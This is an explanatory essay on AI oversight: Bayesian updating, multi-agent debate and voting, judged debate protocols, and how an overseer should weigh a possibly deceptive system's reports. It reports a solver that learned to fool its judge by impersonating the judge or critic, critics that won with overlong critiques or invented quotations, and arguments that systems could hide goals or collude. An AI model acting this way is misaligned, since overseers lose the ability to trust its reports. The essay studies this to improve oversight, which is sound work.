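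Measured on a logarithmic scale, the changes in the models' odds had a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.74 with the changes Bayes' rule required. The correlation was generally higher in larger models, but even in the largest, about a quarter of the changes went in the wrong direction. All the models reacted too weakly to evidence. In the largest, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by about three.

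Another test uses *martingales*, quantities whose expected next value always equals their present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. From a Bayesian's own point of view, their probability for any event must be a martingale. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this condition on simple tasks such as predicting coin tosses.

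Newer models can do much better if they have time and tools. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether betting on models' probabilities could guarantee a loss. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, betting on those probabilities would mean paying $1.10 for two tickets that together always pay $1. The researchers asked such sets of related questions both within one chat and in separate chats, which directly tests whether different runs express one set of probabilities.

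They also built an imaginary science called ProteinWorld, with invented proteins and experiments linked by random probabilities, so that the problem could not have appeared in any model's training data. They gave each model a prior, let it choose experiments and update on the results, and compared its probabilities with the exact posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models computed these posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no closed-form solution.

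Current models can meet the theorem's requirement of correct updating, at least when someone supplies the prior and the probability of each result. An overseer who asks about an old server supplies neither. The model must then choose its own prior, and two copies may choose different ones if their prompts describe the server differently. Konigsberg limits the argument to ordinary language models and suggests that systems with calibrated Bayesian estimates might need separate treatment. A language model that writes and runs its own Bayesian calculation seems to fit both categories.

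### Discussion compared with voting

If models updated well on each other's answers, group discussion should make them more accurate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with taking the most common answer, using groups of five copies of a model and seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. In the discussions below, each copy saw all the others' answers before revising its own, and a final vote decided the group's answer.

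| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Five agents, two rounds of discussion | 74% | 69% |
| Five agents, five rounds of discussion | 71% | 68% |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 77% | 72% |

The gap between voting and discussion depends a lot on the questions. With Qwen, voting scored 99% on arithmetic and two rounds of discussion scored 76%, but both averaged about 73% on the other six sets. With Llama, voting led by more than two points even when arithmetic is excluded. Voting also matched or slightly beat discussion when Choi and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on two of the sets. When they gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and programmer, discussion scored slightly higher than voting on medical questions but far lower on school mathematics.

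These results also count against Konigsberg's claim that divergence between copies provides no evidence. A vote among five copies raised accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, which could not have happened if divergence provided none.

Choi and colleagues use a model to explain why discussion adds so little. Each agent keeps a score for every possible answer, picks answers with probabilities proportional to their scores, and adds one point to an answer each time it hears that answer. Suppose an agent has 6 points for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears five answers, including its own, from agents like itself. On average three are correct, which gives the correct answer 9 points out of 15, still 60%. If all five happen to be correct, the agent's probability of being right rises to 73%, and if only one is, it falls to 47%. On average, though,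 discussion doesn't change this probability, which makes it a martingale.

Rationality requires an agent's beliefs to be a martingale by her own expectations, but not when the truth is held fixed. Suppose Alice gives a plan a 50% chance of being safe and is about to see a test that is right 90% of the time. She expects her estimate to average 50% afterwards. But if the plan is in fact safe, she has a 90% chance of moving to 90% and a 10% chance of moving to 10%, which averages 82%. Real evidence moves people towards the truth on average. In Choi and colleagues' model, the average stays flat even with the truth held fixed, so the agents learn nothing from each other.

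Discussion can then make the final vote worse. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 84% of the time. If discussion makes them all give the same answer but leaves each agent's accuracy at 70%, the majority is also right only 70% of the time. Choi and colleagues improved discussion by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, which raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73% to 76%, still just below voting.

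### Breaking the symmetry

The theorem assumes symmetry, meaning that each agent's probability of being correct equals the average among the agents it hears. Its updating rule is also symmetrical, because every answer gets one point regardless of how good the argument for it is.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a model from Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat voting if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than any alternative. I think the two models differ mainly in whether agents can recognise a good answer. A correct proof should persuade four agents who all made the same mistake, but a bare "yes" should not. Yoa and colleagues make one agent the leader, which answers alone when it is confident and otherwise consults one other agent at a time.

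Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use each other's confidence when revising their answers. If more confident answers are more often correct, and agents give them more weight, the expected probability of being correct rises from round to round. The researchers also drew ten first answers and started the discussion from a varied selection of five. This improves the starting answers but leaves the martingale in place. With Qwen2.5-7B, the selection raised the chance that at least one of the five answers was correct from 79% to 91%.

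On school mathematics problems, that model scored 85% with ordinary discussion, 91% with voting, and 93% with discussion that included both changes. A version that started from similarly varied answers, but had learned to pick the best one without using confidence, scored 89%. So using confidence seems to have helped, though the improvement over voting is small for a method that needs extra training and twice as many first answers.

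Training can also teach models to judge each other's reasoning. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of its own solutions, usually conflicting ones, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. Before training, one round of discussion among five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points below voting on average across four sets of mathematics problems. After training, it scored 4.9 points above voting, at 61.6%. Voting remained useful, since a vote among 32 answers from the trained model (four answers on the easiest set) reached 65%. Liu and colleagues also predict that the benefit of extra rounds shrinks as the agents' answers become more alike. On most of the sets, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

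### When each agent holds part of the evidence

All these agents worked from the same question with no private facts, so discussion could only correct their reasoning. Aumann's theorem is about people with different evidence. Psychologists use *hidden profile* tasks to test how well groups combine such evidence. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members pool what each knows separately.

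*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that the other two towns have good shelter. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam will soon release water. The other two agents hold similar clues about the tunnel to East Town, a supply truck and a fire. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

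The river level is alarming only to someone who knows about the dam, so the clues are complements, like the two coins in the earlier example of false consensus. Exchanging opinions alone might therefore not have been enough, but these agents could say anything, including what their clues were.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67% in groups. On three of the tasks, human groups also scored lower after discussion (39%) than people who had all the facts (60%). Li and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 on three tasks to find out why groups did worse.

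| Condition | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 37% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 47% |
| One agent has instructions to dissent | 49% |
| Every agent's facts are disclosed at the start | 97% |

The agents reasoned well once they had all the relevant facts, but they failed because they did not share what each of them knew. Ordinarily, nobody told them that the others might know different things, which violates Aumann's assumption that everyone knows what everyone else could have observed. Telling them helped only a little. An agent also has to recognize that its own clue matters and keep raising it when three others accept East Town.

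The most capable models have started to manage this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test of the company's Claude models. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Each model completed 400 episodes. With most models, a majority of the group chose the right option in only 17 to 36% of episodes, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 scored about 85%. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

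Trusting a lone dissenter more would not fully solve the problem, because the dissenter may be lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar by checking them for contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that making an agent more trusting or more sceptical in general would improve its results in one experiment and worsen them in the other.

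### Conformity and sameness

Adding members did not help groups in HiddenBench. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though Li and colleagues had only a handful of tasks for each of those sizes. Longer discussion did not reliably help either. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 23% after 15 rounds and fell to 13% after 20.

Pressure from other agents can also lead models to abandon correct answers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which models answered questions correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing a simulated consensus. A single peer arguing for the correct answer reduced these errors. The paper also cites work on naming games, in which models that learned from each other's sampled outputs reached a consensus without any outside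 evidence. An overseer who saw only the final answers could mistake such a consensus for many independent confirmations.

Agents can also agree without influencing each other. When Anthropic had 30 copies of a model start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the company asked each agent in a large group to make something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to each other. Agents with different instructions and histories, or from different companies, should vary more.

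### What a consensus is worth

Sasahara and colleagues give a more exact account of disagreement among AI advisers than the conclusion an overseer might draw, that disagreement is healthy and unanimity suspicious. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about yes-or-no questions. Under the theorem, if independent advisers are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Sasahara and colleagues add that the advisers also become almost certain to disagree visibly, which they define as at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in over 99.999% of cases, yet the overseer sees such a split in 61% of them.

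If each adviser is more than 80% accurate, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes at least as likely as advisers are added, starting at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time and at 14 if each is right 70% of the time. The threshold is 80% because every extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, where p is the probability that each adviser is right and q the probability that each is wrong. These two factors are equal when p = 4q, which gives p = 0.8. An overseer can therefore expect to see competent, independent advisers disagree.

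When advisers are independent and equally accurate, the strength of the evidence from their vote depends only on the margin. If both answers were equally likely at first, the odds that the majority is right are (p/q)^m, where p is the chance that an adviser is right, q is the chance that it is wrong, and m is the margin. With advisers who are right 70% of the time, a vote of 8 to 6 makes the majority about 84% likely to be right, the same as a vote of 2 to 0.

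Real models share errors. According to a formula from Liu and colleagues, N agents' answers with correlation ρ are worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Sasahara and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine AI judges amounted to two effective votes. Under the formula, that would mean a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.3 independent votes.

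Shared errors affect unanimous votes most. Suppose again that each adviser is right 70% of the time. On one question in five, something they have in common makes them all give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. On the rest, they err independently. The table gives the probability that the majority is right.

| Vote | All errors independent | Same answer on one question in five |
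|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 82% |
| 20 to 0 | over 99.999% | 70% |
| 14 to 6 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Twenty independent advisers would almost never all agree, so a unanimous vote almost certainly comes from a question on which the advisers act as one. A vote of 14 to 6 is much better evidence because it shows that they are not acting as one. The example shows why twenty matching answers can deserve less confidence than five, although real models' errors do not divide so neatly into shared and independent ones, and easy questions also produce unanimous votes.

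An overseer can check past votes for this problem if records are available. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time should split 3 to 2 on 44% of questions, but the advisers in the example would split that way on only 35%. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of shared errors, after accounting for easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy.

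Repeated runs of one model on a single question with a fixed prompt are independent, so their splits follow the formula exactly. But if the model is right less than half the time on that question, more runs make the majority more likely to be wrong. This problem doesn't show up in the votes, because a model that is right 30% of the time splits just as often as one that is right 70% of the time.

The overseer should therefore record each agent's first answer, and the facts behind it, before any discussion. As in the old server example, the overseer may be able to settle a question by checking one new log when consulting twenty more copies of the model would not settle it.

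## Debate between AI systems before a judge

An overseer may be able to settle whether anything still uses an old server by checking one log, but first has to know which log to check. Judged debate gives an AI system a reason to find that log. Two systems argue for different answers, and the one that convinces the judge gets the reward. If one debater argues that nothing uses the server, the other can win by pointing to a year-end job in last December's log.

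In an agreement protocol, both parties state what they believe, and the protocol succeeds when their estimates are close. Debaters say whatever helps them win, and the debate succeeds if the judge reaches the correct verdict, even when the debaters still disagree.

A debater's bare claim should therefore not change the judge's belief. A debater will say "the server is idle" if that helps it win, whether or not it is true. An overseer who hears this should stay at 50%, as with a system that would have reported certainty whatever the logs showed. The judge has to learn from checkable evidence, such as the log itself, and from what the other debater fails to rebut.

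Telling debaters to be honest may not help if training rewards something else. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that received a higher reward whenever a judge rejected another system's solution. They told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

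An opposing critic can also uncover problems that an exchange of estimates misses. The two reviewers of the drug pump would both have said 98% and stopped, although the program used milligrams and the settings used micrograms. A critic who could read both parts, and who was rewarded for showing that the installation was unsafe, would have quoted the two units side by side.

### The game and its complexity

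In the game Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing. The developer trains the system on many such games. Afterwards, the system can answer questions without debating, because training has favoured answers it could defend. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

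A complete case for an answer is a tree of arguments, objections, replies to objections and so on. The tree may be too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters choose their best move at each step, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, where a novice who can only count the final score can learn from one game which of two professionals is probably stronger.

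Complexity theory makes the comparison exact. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If one system may submit a solution for H to check, as with a completed sudoku, the class grows to NP. If a second system may then attack the solution, Alice wins when she has a statement x that survives every reply y. With more turns, the question becomes whether

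∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob those marked ∀ ("for all"). Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, can be written in this form with a polynomial number of turns. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

A debate over how many primes are below 1,000 shows how little the judge has to do. The correct count is 168, but suppose Alice claims 169. She must say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and the two numbers must add up to 169. If she correctly says 95 for the lower half, she has to say 74 for the upper half, where the true number is 73. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and she must divide it in the same way. After about ten divisions, she is making a false claim about whether a single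 number is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of 2^1,000 numbers, about a thousand divisions are enough.

The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that we can choose to suit each problem, and it never makes a mistake and cannot be flattered or worn down. An overseer is not chosen to fit the question. The judge must also be able to trust whatever the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

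The experiment in "AI safety via debate" met that condition. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters took turns revealing pixels to support different answers. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

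The prime-counting debate also assumes that Bob knows which half contains the false count. The fastest known method for counting the primes in a range of 2^1,000 numbers takes about 2^500 steps, so no real debater could finish the count.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, as reported in *Debate update*. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

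Their standard example also involves primes. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which, and much of modern cryptography relies on factoring being too hard. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right. In this case he could ask the judge to run the fast test, but most flawed arguments have no such shortcut.

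Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate* in 2023 as one answer. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more, provided the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a system that proposed a change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This requirement gives up the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to produce the whole tree.

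*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the single path but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice's reward in the last round is the difference between the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability, and it is negative if she named the wrong direction.

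Suppose one of Alice's ten claims about factors is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% probability of being true, which commits him to rejecting her argument as a whole. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average and obfuscation no longer helps her.

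Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth on average. This requirement resembles the conversation calibration that lets a doctor and a predictive model agree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can meet it with a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's, but the bound on that extra computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. With ten claims that factor is about a billion, so each step has to divide an argument into only a few parts.

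An honest Alice can count on winning only if two further conditions hold. The first is *provability*, which means that she can correctly answer every smaller claim her argument could lead to. A system that recognises a good plan by something like intuition, but cannot justify the steps, may lose even though it is right.

The second condition is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Suppose Alice's argument has ten correct steps and needs all of them. Bob can reject the argument by saying that exactly one step is false, while giving each step only a 10% chance of being the false one, so ρ is 10. Alice knows that every step is right, so she gains 0.1 by challenging any of them. Suppose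 instead she claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. To reject that claim outright, Bob must doubt the favourable studies by an average of 25%, so ρ is 4 and Alice can gain 0.25 by challenging one of them.

The difference matters more in longer debates, because an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument has d levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's reward below this, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so he would need about 1,500 times as much when ρ is 10.

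If either condition fails, the protocol may reject a true claim, but a dishonest Alice still gains almost nothing on average. For an overseer, rejecting a true claim is better than rewarding dishonesty. The theorem is recent, and its July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The theorem also assumes that the human judgment at the end of each path is correct.

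### Experiments with people as judges

Most experiments before 2025 used questions about a long text. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer them. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate helped when only the debaters could read the text, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Part of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge could not otherwise see.

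Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, about which many already had firm opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two studies in which judges could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right. It was hard to find any help that improved on showing them that output.

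In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. In the basic design, each person acted as a judge, choosing between a true and a false statement, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choosing again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Carro and colleagues also had weaker AI models judge the same debates.

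| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain for people is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debate helped. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a group that learned nothing and guessed the second time would also have improved by about nine points. With only about 90 judges in this condition, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when we include people who read a debate and then discussed it with others, since 61.3% of the combined group were right after reading. Confident judges were also more accurate. Of the 28% who rated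 their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three-quarters were right.

Combining the judges' separate verdicts improved accuracy, but discussion among the judges did not. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

### Experiments with weaker models as judges

The results in the table differ between people and models partly because the two groups differed in what they knew beforehand. Most of the models already answered correctly about 85% of the time or more, so they had less to learn from debate and more chances to be misled by it. That does not explain the result for Gemma-3-4B, which did no better than guessing after reading arguments on both sides.

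Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief before judging. After reading the debate transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. The same transcripts moved the two groups further apart, as the safety test did with Alice and Bob. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief.

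*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for some of these mixed results. In five pairs of models, the weaker model judged the stronger one's solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, with help from a critic that could agree with the solution. The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the improvement came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

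In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could check both conditions before relying on a debate. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no difference.

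These judges assessed systems that had not been trained to persuade them. Kenton and colleagues studied the effect of such training. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, which did not change during training, judged the solutions. Without debate, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. With debate, a critic attacked the solution before the judge ruled, and received the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

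Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without correct answers to check against cannot tell when to stop training.

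The critic could also cheat. With no length limit, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and keeping its answers under 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable.

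Another of their tests bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. This critic improved only slowly, although one trained simply to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. The main difficulty was evidently convincing the judge rather than knowing the truth.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

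*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In August 2026 Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, discussed it for part of a 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. This opening was closer to an exchange of opinions than to a judged debate.

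Yudkowsky opened by claiming that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Irving had set out a case for optimism in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which he co-wrote in 2025 while at the UK's AI Security Institute. The sketch divides the problem into *outer alignment*, which means rewarding the right behaviour, and *inner alignment*, which means that the system aims at what the reward was meant to encourage. It proposes that debate could solve outer alignment, given good human judgments, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough possible strategies. Continued training while the system is in use would then solve inner alignment well enough where the stakes are low, because no single mistake would be a disaster.

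The best argument for this approach is that people only have to judge small claims correctly. They need not understand everything a superhuman system does, because an equally capable opponent looks for the claim that matters. Prover-estimator debate would also reveal some training failures. If the systems cannot break their arguments into stable parts that they can justify, the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold, so the developer can see that training has not worked.

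The case for Yudkowsky's pessimism starts with the argument in *The Problem*, an essay he co-wrote (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), that superhuman AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. A system with such a goal could argue honestly throughout training because honesty earned rewards, and act on the goal later. Two debaters with the same hidden goal might also decline to expose each other, because the game would be zero-sum in rewards but not in what they cared about. The theorems do not exclude either possibility, because they assume that each debater plays to win and they guarantee correct answers only on average. A single wrong answer about an irreversible action could do permanent harm.

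His claim about institutions could be true even if the theory is sound. A company would have to pay for slower training and stop when the results were poor, even while its competitors carried on.

Irving's sketch does not refute Yudkowsky on the central danger, because its argument about inner alignment covers only low-stakes uses. Irving has said that follow-up experiments on oversight were too small or limited to detect obfuscated arguments, so their successes are weak evidence that such arguments are no longer a problem. A more capable debater would probably be better at producing them.

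### When the systems have goals of their own

A developer can make debaters oppose each other by choosing their rewards, but outside training, an overseer may have to consult systems whose makers share only some of the overseer's goals. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why messages lose information in such cases.

Suppose an AI system knows a plan's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overseer initially considers every value equally likely. The overseer wants to set the amount of testing equal to the risk, while the system prefers 0.1 less. If the overseer believed precise reports, the system would understate every risk by 0.1. The overseer would learn to add 0.1, the system would understate further, and precise reports would become useless.

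The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for the rest. The overseer responds with the average risk in the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. When the risk is exactly 0.7, the system wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If the system wanted a response 0.25 below the true risk, instead of 0.1 below, the overseer could learn nothing from its messages.

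A second system with a different bias can help. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. They show that she can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system if her utility function is approximately a weighted average of the systems' utility functions, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 (that is, if it lies approximately within their *convex hull*).

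Suppose a hospital asks two AI systems whether to switch off a server. Both systems can find out whether the server is needed. System A's maker profits from savings, and System B's maker gets the blame for any outage. The table shows how much better or worse each party considers switching the server off, compared with keeping it on.

| | Server idle | Server needed |
|---|---|---|
| System A | +6 | +2 |
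| System B | −2 | −10 |
| Hospital | +2 | −4 |

System A always prefers the server off and System B always prefers it on, so the hospital can't trust either one alone. But the hospital's values are exactly the average of theirs, so any information that makes the hospital better off on average must also benefit at least one of the systems.

If half of such servers are needed, an uninformed hospital will keep them all, because switching one off has an average value of −1. System A then gains by revealing which ones are idle. It would gain more by also passing off some needed servers as idle, but System B would benefit from exposing those. If only a quarter are needed, an uninformed hospital will switch them all off, and System B gains by revealing which ones are needed. As long as the hospital is making mistakes that the systems could correct, one of them would do better by telling it everything,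 so the outcome is stable only once the hospital knows enough to avoid those mistakes.

This argument assumes that each system commits in advance to a way of answering, and that the user knows what it is. In Crawford and Sobel's model, nobody can commit in this way. A real vendor might publish its system's instructions or let outsiders test it, but users would still have to trust that the system behaves the same way when they rely on it.

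Collina and colleagues also prove versions for users who sometimes choose a worse action by mistake, and for users who try several systems and keep the best one. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, considers many users with different goals. A similar result holds if providers can tailor their systems to each user. But if each provider must treat all users alike, the systems may tell users nothing useful, even under the same condition, because a provider that would gain by informing one hospital might lose by informing another.

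The guarantee disappears if all the systems share a bias. Suppose an outage does System B's maker no harm either, and System B values switching off an idle server at +4 and a needed one at +1. Every weighted average of the two systems' values for switching off a needed server is now positive, while the hospital's value is −4. If a quarter of servers are needed, the hospital will switch them all off by default, and neither system has any reason to warn it. Adding one system whose maker had to pay for outages might restore the guarantee, but adding ten more with the same bias would not.

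Simulations in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* follow the same pattern. Competition reliably helped the user when her utility function was approximately within the hull, but not always when it was outside. The paper also tests how easily this condition is met. On a wide range of survey questions, a weighted average of several language models' opinions came closer to people's opinions than any single model did. Variations on one prompt also quickly became diverse enough to approximate a given set of judgments about films or ethics.

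However, it is easier to produce different opinions than different interests. A hospital can rephrase a prompt twenty times and get twenty different views about risk, all from a system whose maker earns more when the server is off. Before relying on competition, the hospital should check whether each of the mistakes that would hurt it most would also hurt at least one of the systems it consults.

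## When an overseer should move towards an AI system's view

Aumann's theorem treats both parties alike and assumes their reports are truthful. A hospital appoints an overseer because it can't make either assumption. The AI system may be more capable than the overseer, and it may be trying to mislead. Debate before a judge can expose some lies, but often the overseer has only one system's report and has to decide how far to move towards its view.

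### What the word "safe" is worth

Suppose an overseer gives a plan a probability of 0.7 of being safe, and then asks the system that proposed it. An honest system judges plans correctly 95% of the time and reports its judgment. A deceptive one always says "safe". If the overseer is certain that the system is honest, hearing "safe" gives

P(safe | "safe") = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.665/0.680 ≈ 0.98.

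Now suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is deceptive, whether or not the plan is safe. The overseer could hear "safe" in four ways:

| | Plan is safe | Plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest system says "safe" | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.4655 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0105 |
| Deceptive system says "safe" | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2100 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0900 |
| Total | 0.6755 | 0.1005 |

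The overseer should therefore move to 0.6755/0.7760, or about 0.87. The remaining risk is 13% instead of 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of deception. If the system were infallible when honest, the 0.87 would rise only to 0.89, whereas halving the chance of deception would raise it to 0.92. An overseer in this position gains more from evidence about the system's honesty than from a more accurate system.

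A warning is different. Only an honest system ever says "unsafe" in this example, so that word takes the overseer down to 0.11 even if deception is likely. (This would change if a deceptive system sometimes wanted to block good plans.)

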